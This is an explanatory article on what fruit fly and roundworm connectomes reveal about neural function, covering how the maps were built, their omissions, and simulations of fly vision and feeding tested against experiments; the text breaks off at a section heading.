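# Fly brain connectomes and what wiring alone reveals about neural function

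## Neurons, synapses and the question of what wiring determines

A connectome is a map of a nervous system that records which neurons connect to which, and how many chemical synapses (the contact points where one neuron signals to another) make up each connection. In 2023 and 2024, researchers finished maps of the whole brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, one for a larva and one for an adult. Modellers have built computer simulations from these maps and from older maps of parts of the fly's visual system, and compared the simulated activity with recordings from living flies. The comparisons bear on an old dispute in neuroscience about how much of what a brain does follows from its wiring. They also interest people who study artificial neural networks, because those networks also store what they learn in a table of connections.

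### Neurons and chemical synapses

A neuron is a cell that signals through changes in voltage. Its membrane maintains a difference in electrical potential between the inside and outside of the cell, called the membrane voltage. Without input, the voltage settles at the neuron's resting potential. Input can raise it (depolarization) or lower it (hyperpolarization). The voltage takes time to respond, and after a period called the time constant it has covered about 63% of the distance to its new level. A neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds can closely follow a fast flicker in its input. One with a time constant of 200 milliseconds responds more slowly, so it blurs the flicker and retains a trace of recent input.

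At a chemical synapse, the sending (presynaptic) neuron releases a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptor proteins on the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron. The synapse's sign is excitatory if this raises the receiving neuron's voltage and inhibitory if it lowers it. The sign depends on both the transmitter and the receptor, and electron microscope images do not show it directly. In the fly, acetylcholine generally excites, while GABA, histamine and usually glutamate inhibit. One type of light-sensing cell in the fly's eye, R8, probably releases both acetylcholine and histamine, so its effect on a target can depend on whether the target makes a histamine receptor.

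Many neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a long fibre and release transmitter when a spike arrives. Many neurons in the early stages of fly vision instead release transmitter without spiking, and release more as their voltage rises. Neurons also influence one another in ways that a map of chemical synapses doesn't show. Electrical synapses pass current directly between cells, and neuromodulators, which include hormones and dopamine-like substances, can spread beyond a single synapse and change how groups of neurons behave.

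### A simulated neuron

A model of a circuit needs a rule for turning input into voltage. The rule in Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, is simple and typical of the field:

$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(V_j) + V_i^{\text{rest}} + e_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, $\tau_i$ its time constant and $V_i^{\text{rest}}$ its resting potential. The term $e_i$ is input from outside the circuit, such as light, and is zero for all but the light-sensing cells. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how strongly neuron $j$ acts on neuron $i$, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The function $f$ leaves positive voltages unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, because it represents transmitter release, which cannot be negative.

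Suppose a neuron has a resting potential of 0.5, in arbitrary units, and three inputs. An excitatory neuron at voltage 2 with weight +0.3 contributes +0.6. An inhibitory neuron at voltage 1 with weight −0.4 contributes −0.4. A third neuron has a larger weight, +0.8, but its voltage is −1, so $f$ returns zero and it contributes nothing. The voltage moves toward 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.7. Starting at 0.5 with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, it reaches about 0.63 after 50 milliseconds. The strongest of the three connections had no effect, which could not be predicted from the wiring alone.

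The function $f$ is the model's only nonlinearity. Without it, a network of any size could only compute weighted sums of its inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Its response to two events together would always equal the sum of its responses to each. Neuroscientists call equations of this family rate models because $f(V)$ usually stands for the rate at which a neuron fires spikes.

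### From the eye to the first motion-sensitive cells

The fruit fly's eye consists of roughly 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal grid, each with its own lens and eight photoreceptors (light-sensing cells). The optic lobe, behind the eye, is a stack of four layers of tissue called the lamina, the medulla, the lobula and the lobula plate. These layers repeat the eye's grid, with a column of cells running inward for each facet. Many types of neuron occur exactly once per column. A cell's name usually reflects its place or shape. L cells start in the lamina, Mi cells stay within the medulla, Tm cells cross from the medulla to the lobula, and T cells are T-shaped.

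The fly's visual system separates signals about brightening and darkening early on. An ON cell depolarizes more strongly when light increases, and an OFF cell when light decreases. Which type a cell is depends largely on whether the synapses leading to it excite or inhibit. Photoreceptors release histamine, which inhibits the lamina cells L1 and L2, so their voltage drops when light increases. A later inhibitory step can reverse the response again. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) describes the experiment that separated the two pathways. Joesch and colleagues blocked the output of L1 and found that large motion-sensitive cells deep in the optic lobe responded less to brightening. When they blocked L2, the same cells responded less to darkening.

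A single photoreceptor cannot signal the direction of motion, because a bar passing in front of it depolarizes it equally whichever way the bar travels. To detect direction, a circuit has to compare neighbouring points over time. According to Borst and colleagues, this requires inputs from at least two places, a delay on one of them, and a nonlinear step where they meet. Two classic proposals meet these requirements in different ways, and the simulated neuron above can imitate a simplified version of either.

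Suppose a fast-responding neuron receives signals from two facets, A on the left and B on the right, and a spot of light takes 20 milliseconds to travel between them. Each signal is a short pulse of size 1. The signal from A passes through a slow cell that delays it by 20 milliseconds, while the signal from B arrives immediately. When the spot moves right, it lights A first, so the two pulses reach the neuron together. When it moves left, they arrive 40 milliseconds apart.

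If both connections have a weight of +1 and the neuron has a resting potential of −1, a single pulse lifts the voltage to 0, which does not pass the threshold, while two pulses together lift it to 1. Rightward motion brings the two pulses together, so the neuron responds only to rightward motion. Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed a detector based on this idea after watching beetles turn on a small maze, although their version multiplies the two signals and then subtracts the output of a mirror-image unit. If the weight from A is instead −1 and the resting potential is 0, the two pulses cancel during rightward motion. Leftward motion lets the pulse from B through on its own, so the neuron responds to leftward motion. Barlow and Levick proposed a veto of this kind for cells in the rabbit's retina.

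In the fly, T4 and T5 are the first direction-selective cells, meaning that they respond more strongly to motion in one direction (the preferred direction) than in the opposite one (the null direction). T4 cells receive input in the medulla and respond to moving bright edges, while T5 cells receive input in the lobula and respond to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, labelled a to d, whose fibres end in the four layers of the lobula plate. According to *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, these layers correspond to front-to-back, back-to-front, upward and downward motion. Borst and colleagues recount that Maisak and colleagues established this by giving T4 and T5 cells a protein that glows when a neuron is active and showing the flies moving stripes and edges. In separate experiments, when researchers blocked both cell types, the large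 cells downstream lost their response to motion and tethered walking flies stopped turning with a moving scene.

This makes T4 and T5 a good test for any claim about wiring. Physiologists know what the cells do from recordings made independently of the connectome, so a model's predictions about them can be shown right or wrong. The mechanism is less settled. Borst and colleagues concluded that the cells both amplify motion in the preferred direction and suppress motion in the null direction, while the voltage recordings that Lappalainen and colleagues used for comparison show only the suppression.

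### Weights in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of other units by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the network's error on example data, until the network does its task well.

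Lappalainen and colleagues also trained networks of this sort, to recognize handwritten digits, as a test bed for their method. The equation for a unit was

$$V_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(V_j) + V_i^{\text{rest}}$$

which is the fly neuron's equation with time and outside input removed. Machine-learning researchers would call the last term a bias. Six layers of 128 units stood between the image and the answer, so that a full set of connections from one of these layers to the next would be a table of 128 rows and 128 columns, with 16,384 weights in it.

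The adult fly's connectome fits the same format. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes it as a matrix with about 139,000 rows and columns, where each entry indicates how strongly two neurons connect and most entries are zero. An artificial weight gives the exact strength and sign of a connection, but a synapse count has no sign and is only a proxy for strength, since ten synapses between one pair of cell types may have less effect than five between another. The connectome also lacks time constants and resting potentials, which modellers group with the strength of a single synapse as physiological parameters.

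### Fixing a function and reading it

In 2012 the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the worth of connectomes at Columbia University. According to The Transmitter, Seung argued that a full map could reveal the brain's computations, including those behind perception and memory. Movshon replied that knowing every connection would still not explain how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. Their disagreement raises two separate questions. The first is whether wiring alone determines what a circuit does. The second is whether a person can work out what the circuit does from its wiring diagram.

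The motion detectors on the previous pages show that wiring alone may not determine function. Both had the same two connections from the same two facets, with the same slow cell on the same side, but changing one sign and one resting potential reversed the direction to which the neuron responded. Moving the delay from A to B would also have reversed it, without any change of sign. A bare diagram of that circuit is compatible with rightward selectivity, leftward selectivity and, if the resting potential is low enough, no response at all. This is called underdetermination, meaning that the known facts fit several functions. Two connections are very few, however, and in a real circuit every further connection may rule out some of the alternatives.

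Lappalainen and colleagues give more general grounds for doubt. Mathematicians have proved that large enough artificial networks can approximate practically any function, which implies that networks with very different connections can perform the same task. Engineers see this when they train several designs on one problem. A task therefore does not determine a unique wiring diagram. Nor does a wiring diagram determine a unique task, because biological circuits with the same connections can behave differently. Lappalainen and colleagues cite *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012), a review in which Eve Marder describes how neuromodulators alter both the firing of neurons and the effective strength of synapses, and concludes that the connectome provides only a "minimal structure". They conclude that neither the connections alone nor the task alone can determine how a circuit works.

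A wiring diagram can determine a function that nobody is able to read from it. In an artificial network, the weights, biases and nonlinearity are all known exactly, and together they fix the output for every possible input. Yet a person who looks at 16,384 numbers does not see a digit recognizer, and researchers who pursue weight-based interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network computes mainly from its weights, find it difficult. People can also infer a function that the wiring does not determine, because they bring outside knowledge to the diagram. A neuron that runs just under the skin and connects to the cells that drive muscles is probably a touch sensor, even if its connections would also allow a different function.

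White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the first connectome of a whole animal in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They pieced it together by hand from electron micrographs of several roundworms, and it covered 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, recalls that researchers could infer from it how the worm crawls and how it backs away from a light touch, and that they confirmed both by killing the relevant cells with a laser. He adds that they found no clear circuits in the head, where any neuron can reach nearly any other in a few steps.

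## What the larval and adult fly connectomes record and omit

White and colleagues traced the roundworm's 302 neurons by hand. An adult fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many, and mapping it took automatic image analysis and about 33 person-years of human correction. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses in one adult female. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) maps the brain of a six-hour-old female larva, which has 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses.

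Both maps record where synapses are and which neurons they join. Each synapse in the adult map is a pair of locations, one on the neuron that releases transmitter and one on the neuron that receives it. A connection's synapse count is the number of such pairs that two neurons share. A release site in the fly usually faces several neurons, and one that faces four counts as four synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues reserve the word connectome for a map of an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain. They acknowledge that one could reasonably require the map to include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord.

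### From a brain to a table of connections

Zheng and colleagues made the images for the adult map from the brain of a single seven-day-old fly. They cut it into slices 40 nanometres thick and photographed every slice in an electron microscope at 4 nanometres per pixel. Resolution is therefore ten times coarser in depth than within a slice, so a thin branch can shift noticeably from one image to the next. The left lamina had partly torn away from the medulla, so the tracing of some lamina cells is less accurate on that side. Project members also noticed that the images were mirror-reversed, based on the cells that connect to a lopsided structure called the asymmetric body. The labels now give the correct side, but the images are still reversed.

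Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned the slices and used a neural network to mark the boundaries between cells. Software then joined the enclosed regions across slices into candidate neurons. Such software sometimes merges two neurons that only touch or splits one neuron into pieces.

Human proofreaders then corrected the result. They came from fly laboratories, paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and Eyewire, an online game in which volunteers trace neurons. They concentrated on each neuron's "backbone", the thicker branches that contain microtubules (the cell's internal scaffolding), and attached the fine "twigs" only when they came across them or when someone asked for them. When Dorkenwald and colleagues put 826 neurons through another round of proofreading, the earlier version scored 99.2% against the new one by volume. Scoring by volume gives more weight to thick branches, but most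 receiving sites are on twigs. Proofread neurons account for 93.7% of the detected release sites but only 44.7% of the receiving sites. Of the roughly 130 million synapses that the software detected in the whole brain, 54.5 million have a proofread neuron at both ends.

Connections with few synapses are the most likely to be missing from the map. Suppose, as a rough model, that each receiving site has a 45% chance of being attached to its neuron, independently of the others. A connection with two real synapses then has a 30% chance of being missed (0.55 × 0.55). A connection with ten has well under a 1% chance of being missed, although on average only four or five of its synapses appear. This fits Dorkenwald and colleagues' assessment that the map contains nearly all connections with more than nine synapses and misses some of the small ones. More proofreading would help little, since raising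 the share of attached sites from 44.7% to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 further fragments.

Winding and colleagues relied much more on people. Several tracers, helped by software, followed each larval neuron from its cell body to the ends of its branches. They linked 75% of the synaptic sites to a neuron, and most of the rest lay on small dendritic fragments. As a check, they fully proofread ten randomly chosen neurons. Of the connections between neurons, 74% stayed the same and most of the others gained a few synapses, so the usual error in both maps is missing synapses.

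### Detecting synapses and choosing a threshold

Buhmann and colleagues built the separate neural network that found the synapses in the adult images. It misses real synapses more often than it detects false ones. Its training examples came from only a few brain regions, so it is less accurate on some cell types, particularly sensory neurons.

To limit false detections, Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only if it has at least five synapses. If errors are independent, five false detections between the same two neurons are very unlikely. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, an analysis of the fly's wiring, Buhmann and colleagues claimed about 95% accuracy for connections after a similar filter. The threshold also removes most connections. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, the companion paper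 on cell types, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) count about 15.1 million connections without it and 2.7 million with it.

The right threshold depends on the region and the question. Matsliah and colleagues found that a threshold of two synapses was enough for the optic lobe. Winding and colleagues focus on strong connections in the larva, but they warn that weak ones might help hold a neuron at a particular voltage, add useful noise, or contribute to differences in behaviour between individuals. A threshold removes these weak connections along with the errors.

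### Assigning transmitters and cell types

The images show where a synapse is but do not directly show which transmitter it uses. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to infer the transmitter from the appearance of the release site. The classifier chooses among acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate, dopamine, serotonin and octopamine. It does not include histamine, which the fly's photoreceptors release, so a modeller has to add it from other evidence.

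Dorkenwald and colleagues assign each neuron a single transmitter by combining the predictions for all its outgoing synapses, which they consider highly accurate in aggregate but possibly wrong for any given synapse. They then assign signs by the usual rule for the fly, counting all glutamate neurons as inhibitory. Both steps are simplifications. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* reports gene activity in 7,102 larval fly neurons, of which 612 had markers for both GABA and glutamate and 361 for both GABA and acetylcholine. A cell with both markers may not release both transmitters. If it does, the GABA and glutamate combination is still inhibitory under the rule, but the GABA and acetylcholine combination mixes inhibition with excitation, and the map records only one of them.

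The last step groups neurons into cell types. Models usually give all cells of a type the same physical properties, so a grouping mistake carries over into the simulation. Schlegel and colleagues labelled 8,453 types in the adult brain. They tested earlier labels using the "hemibrain", a partial map of another female fly's brain that Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) published in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. The hemibrain covers about half of the brain and has more than 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses, according to Pipkin's (2020) *Mapping the mind of a fly*.

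Schlegel and colleagues tested whether each of the hemibrain's 5,235 types, which were defined by shape, appeared as the same distinct group of cells in the new brain. They found 56% of the types without ambiguity and another 13% after merging or splitting some of them, but could not reliably identify the remaining 32%. They estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a close match in shape in the new map, so the difficulty was in deciding where to separate similar neighbours. Boundaries drawn from one side of one animal often did not hold in the next. They therefore proposed defining a type as a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in a different brain than to any other cell in their own.

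### Depth and recurrence in the larval brain

The larval map is small enough for researchers to follow routes through the entire brain. Winding and colleagues counted the connections, or hops, between the sensory neurons and the neurons that carry signals out of the brain. Every output neuron receives sensory input within three hops, and most also receive input from the same sense by longer routes.

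To measure those longer routes, they simulated a signal spreading from neuron to neuron, with a higher chance of crossing connections that have more synapses. Signals from the senses usually reached the neurons that descend to the nerve cord in three to six hops, and rarely took more than eight. Experiments had confirmed only pathways of up to five hops in the larva, so there is no evidence that signals travel along the longest routes in the wiring.

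The larval connectome also contains many loops. A neuron counts as recurrent if it can send a signal to another neuron within five hops and that neuron can send one back within five. By this definition, 41% of the larval brain's neurons are recurrent, but recurrence varies greatly by cell type. The most recurrent neurons belong to the circuit that adjusts what the larva has learned. In the mushroom body, the insect's learning centre, dopamine neurons provide the teaching signal, and on average 57% of the neurons they can reach can send signals back to them. For Kenyon cells, which represent stimuli such as odours in the same structure, the figure is 0.1%.

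The simulated signals ignore whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so the results describe which neurons could influence one another. A loop on this map could amplify activity, damp it or leave it nearly unchanged. Winding and colleagues compare the layer-skipping routes with residual networks, a machine learning design in which some connections bypass layers, and suggest that such shortcuts could make up for a limited number of neurons. Their evidence is the similarity in structure, since they did not test what the larva loses without the shortcuts.

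### The adult map and its successors

About 85% of the neurons in the adult fly brain have all their synapses inside the brain, and 77,536 of these lie entirely within the optic lobes and the small centres that serve the three simple eyes on top of the head. A typical neuron receives input from 11 others and sends output to 13, counting only connections of five or more synapses. A few neurons have far more partners, such as CT1, which inhibits cells across the optic lobe and sends output to more than 6,000 of them.

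Dorkenwald and colleagues, like Winding's group, traced how signals spread from the senses, and found that signals from any sense could reach almost every neuron of the central brain. The companion paper *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes such network properties in more detail, using an earlier release with 127,978 neurons. The missing cells are mostly photoreceptors that proofreaders had not yet finished, and according to the paper they should not change the brain-wide results much. In the roundworm's head, having so many neurons within reach of one another had made it hard to pick out circuits. In the fly, too, a list of possible routes rarely isolates the one that matters.

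The gap between structure and function is widest in the optic lobe. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, notes that researchers have sorted all of its roughly 40,000 neurons into types, but physiologists have recorded visual responses from fewer than 20% of its more than 200 intrinsic types. A model that could predict the remaining types' responses from wiring would therefore be very useful, which is one reason so much modelling concentrates on fly vision.

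Nern and colleagues (2025) mapped a complete optic lobe in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*. The visual system is especially well suited to transmitter prediction because its cell types repeat many times and gene-expression studies had already identified the transmitters of dozens of those types. Berg and colleagues (2026) mapped the central nervous system of a male, whose brain differs in known ways from a female's. Another project mapped a brain and nerve cord together. In the 2024 map, the fibres that run from the brain to the body stop at the neck, so researchers had to match them to fibres in a different female's nerve cord.

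### How far wiring repeats between brains

A map of one brain helps us understand others only if the wiring recurs. Schlegel and colleagues compared three brain halves: the left and right sides of one adult female brain, and the hemibrain. They grouped neurons by cell type and checked whether connections between types in one half also existed in another. They found 53% of the hemibrain's connections in the adult female brain, and about 60% of connections on one side of that brain also appeared on the other.

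Most of the connections that did not recur had few synapses. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of the other brain, and a 16% chance of appearing in both. Connections with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. These larger connections make up 16% of the total but contain about 79% of all synapses. The pattern is the same in the larva, where two thirds of the connections have only one or two synapses. Most of those have no counterpart on the other side of the brain, but more than 95% of the connections with at least ten synapses have one.

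Connections vary more in strength than in whether they exist. A connection with 30 synapses in the hemibrain has 29 on average in the other fly, but a quarter of such connections have fewer than 13. Even within one brain, a quarter of the 30-synapse connections on the left have 21 or fewer on the right. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the known rates of missing fragments and faulty synapse detection to see how much of this variation comes from mapping errors. About 65% of the differences between the two sides fell within the range that errors alone would produce. They advise against treating a difference of 30% or less as meaningful. These differences matter to modellers because models trained on one reconstruction can fail when run on another.

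Some differences between the brains are clearly biological. The neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from another neuron, PLP146, on the right side of the new brain, but none on the left side or in the hemibrain. The new brain has about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side, and the hemibrain has 1,917. The flies seem to compensate for this difference in cell number, since Schlegel and colleagues found signs that the mushroom body adjusts its total excitatory input while keeping the ratio of excitation to inhibition steady. If so, two animals can reach a similar balance with different numbers of cells and synapses. Three brain halves from two females are too few to establish how much the species varies, and the hemibrain's cut edges account for part of the difference between the flies.

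### What the maps leave out

The fly maps, unlike the roundworm connectome, omit electrical synapses because the images are too coarse to identify them reliably. Two fly neurons with no connection on the map could still have correlated activity because an electrical synapse joins them. A model built from the map and fitted to recordings of those neurons could reproduce this correlation only through chemical synapses, and might assign them the wrong strengths.

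The classifier identifies neurons that probably release the neuromodulators dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, but the map does not show how far these substances spread or which cells respond. Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons also use as signals, are harder to detect, and Nern and colleagues write that robust methods for doing so do not yet exist. The wiring diagram does not show which of these substances is acting on a circuit.

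The connectomes also omit the receptors on the receiving cell, which can determine whether a connection excites or inhibits. Kenyon cells release acetylcholine, which normally excites, so the usual rule would label their connections as excitatory. But Winding and colleagues point out that in the adult fly, Kenyon cells' connections onto one another's axons turned out to be inhibitory, because the axon endings have an inhibitory receptor for acetylcholine. About a quarter of the larva's synapses run from one axon to another, so this kind of error could affect many connections.

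Evidence is mixed on whether synapse count is a good stand-in for connection strength. Winding and colleagues cite evidence that the number of synapses accurately predicts their total surface area, which relates to strength. But Dorkenwald and colleagues note that the conductance of an inhibitory synapse (how much current it lets through at a given voltage) can be ten times that of an excitatory one. Inhibition can also be "shunting", meaning that it lets current leak out of the cell and so shrinks the effect of other inputs, rather than subtracting a fixed amount from the voltage. Models assume either one strength per synapse for the whole brain, as simulations of the full map have done, or a separate strength for each pair of cell types.

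The maps also lack the ion channels in each neuron's membrane. These proteins let charged particles through and largely determine the neuron's resting potential, its time constant and whether it spikes. Without them, the map doesn't show which cells are fast and which are slow, a difference that the two-facet motion detector needs. Parts of some large fly neurons also work somewhat independently, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that a map might therefore need to treat one such neuron, CT1, as many small nodes. The data include synapse locations, so a modeller could make this change, but most current models use one voltage per neuron.

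The images show glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons and help clear transmitter from around synapses, but the finished map includes very little of them. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that 13% of the cell bodies in the adult dataset belong to glia or other non-neuronal cells, and proofreaders have completed only a few of these cells. Models therefore represent the surroundings of every synapse as the same.

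Finally, the adult map shows a seven-day-old fly at one moment and does not reveal which connections recent experience had strengthened. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, give the fly's head compass, which tracks the direction the animal is facing, as an example of a circuit altered by plasticity (lasting change in connections). They describe plasticity and neuromodulation as ways of selecting some connections from a larger set. On this view, a connectome records, in part, a set of possible circuits, only some of which are active at a given time.

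### Testing anatomy against measured signals in the roundworm

Randi and colleagues tested a connectome directly. They engineered roundworms whose neurons respond to a light pulse and glow when their calcium rises, a sign of activity. They held each worm still and stimulated one neuron in its head every 30 seconds, with a pulse of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. The method shows whether activity in one neuron causes activity in another, which recordings of spontaneous activity cannot do.

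A pair counted as functionally connected if the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and 1,310 pairs (6%) did. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate, because the method can detect inhibition only in a neuron that is already active. Responses also varied between trials and between worms, and for some pairs the sign of the response changed. Many pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor a separate test for the absence of one, so the 6% is a lower bound.

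A stimulated neuron can affect another through many indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues needed a model to compare these results with the wiring. They simulated the worm's network using synapse counts to set the strength of connections, gene expression to infer whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, and standard assumptions about timing. The predictions were partly right. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses, and neurons with a direct connection were more likely to pass signals than neurons several hops apart.

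Overall, though, the predictions were poor. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram showed no functional connection, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a strong one. The predicted response sizes had an R² below 0, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

This could mean that the wiring lacks important information, or that the model's assumptions about the missing details were wrong. To partly separate these explanations, Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but stayed poor, so wrong strengths and signs were only part of the problem, at least within the model's simplified equations. Its assumptions about timing and nonlinearity could also be wrong.

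Signals that travel outside synapses might also help explain the mismatch with the anatomy. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack the protein UNC-31, which neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other modulators from one type of storage vesicle. A smaller share of neuron pairs were functionally connected in the mutants, and the mutants' measured signals fitted the anatomy better, although still not well. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally unconnected in the mutants.

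The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses. The wiring model predicted that stimulating RID would have no effect on the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The three neurons have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and the shortest wired routes to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four available worm connectomes. Even perfect synapse counts would not reveal this channel of communication. Some such signals took effect in less than a second, about as fast as many synaptic signals in the experiment.

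The researchers also asked which description best predicts neural activity in unstimulated worms. They recorded spontaneous activity and measured how strongly it was correlated between each pair of neurons. Synapse counts alone predicted these correlations badly. The simulation based on the connectome did better, and one based on the measured signals did best, especially when the researchers drove it through a chosen set of six neurons. That result favours measurement over anatomy, but the comparison is not entirely even, because the signal-based simulation takes its timing from data and the connectome-based one takes it from general assumptions.

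The engineered worms in this experiment moved much more slowly than normal ones, at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second against 0.15, so their nervous systems may also pass signals differently. Stimulating one neuron at a time cannot show how several inputs combine. The importance of peptides may also depend on body size, because they must diffuse to their targets. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusion may work unusually well in an animal as small as the worm, and that in larger mammalian brains the same signals could be slower, weaker or limited to shorter distances.

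## Simulating the whole fly brain with synapse counts as weights

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated almost the whole adult fly brain from its wiring. Most of the predictions they could check were right, even though wiring had been a poor guide to how signals spread in the roundworm. Their model relies almost entirely on wiring. Every neuron has the same physical properties, the strength of each connection is its synapse count with a plus or minus sign, and the model has only one adjustable number.

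### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

The model is of a type called leaky integrate-and-fire. It differs from a rate model in that a neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires a separate spike, after which the voltage resets. Two equations describe neuron $i$:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage and $g_i$ is the input the neuron is currently receiving, in millivolts. Each time another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by

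$$w_{ji} = \pm\, n_{ji}\, W_{\text{syn}}$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $W_{\text{syn}}$ is the effect of a single synapse.

Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the constants from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. The resting potential is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 millivolts, the time constant $T$ is 20 milliseconds, and the input $g$ fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neuron, and a neuron cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds after it fires. The synapse counts come from an earlier release of the FlyWire map that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe, and this release has 127,400 proofread neurons. The signs of the weights follow the usual rule for the fly, and the 7% of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine count as excitatory.

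The free parameter is $W_{\text{syn}}$, which Shiu and colleagues set to 0.275 millivolts. A spike arriving through 20 synapses then raises $g$ by 5.5 millivolts, and the receiving neuron's voltage peaks about 0.9 millivolts above rest some 9 milliseconds later. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so nine input neurons with 20 synapses each would have to fire together to make the target fire once. Three firing steadily at 100 spikes per second could also make it fire, because their effects accumulate.

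To simulate a taste, the researchers make the neurons that sense it fire at random times, at an average rate they choose. They record which other neurons fire over one simulated second and average the results of 30 such runs. Without this input, every neuron in the model stays silent.

### Predictions about feeding

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues chose this behaviour because the brain map contains the whole circuit, from taste neurons to the motor neurons of the proboscis, whereas most other movements depend on the nerve cord. They focused on MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, so that they could compare its simulated firing with a visible movement.

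They set $W_{\text{syn}}$ so that sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes per second would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar in the model is therefore partly a result of the tuning. Other details of the response were not tuned. For example, stimulating the sugar neurons on one side drives the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis toward the food.

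As a control, Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, keeping only their overall distribution. The real wiring activated MN9 in every simulation, but only 1 of 100 shuffled versions did. This shows that some features of the wiring matter, but the test is lenient because the single free parameter had been set on the real wiring with this same stimulus, and because a random shuffle destroys almost all of the brain's organization at once. The control therefore cannot show which features were important.

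Experiments on live flies are stronger evidence. They had already identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger extension of the proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9 when stimulated directly. Simulated silencing identified three of the five types that flies need in order to respond to sugar, counting a neuron as necessary if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20%.

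In a broader screen, the team then located 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region in the map and used optogenetics (genetic engineering that lets light switch neurons on or off) to activate each type in ten flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and activating 10 of them did lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. The predictions were 95% correct, but always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. The model found 10 of those 14 with one false positive, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

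The model's most surprising prediction was that taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e inhibit MN9. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, strong input from bitter-sensing neurons silenced MN9 even when the sugar signal was strong, but strong Ir94e input did not. The flies behaved the same way. Activating either group of neurons reduced proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution, but when the solution was twenty times as concentrated, only the bitter neurons stopped the flies from extending the proboscis.

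In the model, sugar and water also shared much of their circuitry. At matched levels of MN9 activity, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions in flies. Silencing five of the six cell types predicted to be necessary for the response to water reduced it, and silencing four of the five predicted to be unnecessary made no difference. Silencing the sugar neurons also made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, which nobody had reported before.

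Of the 164 predictions that could be compared with experimental data, 91% agreed. Excluding the screen, in which most cell types had no effect, 84% of the rest agreed.

### A second circuit, with the same parameter

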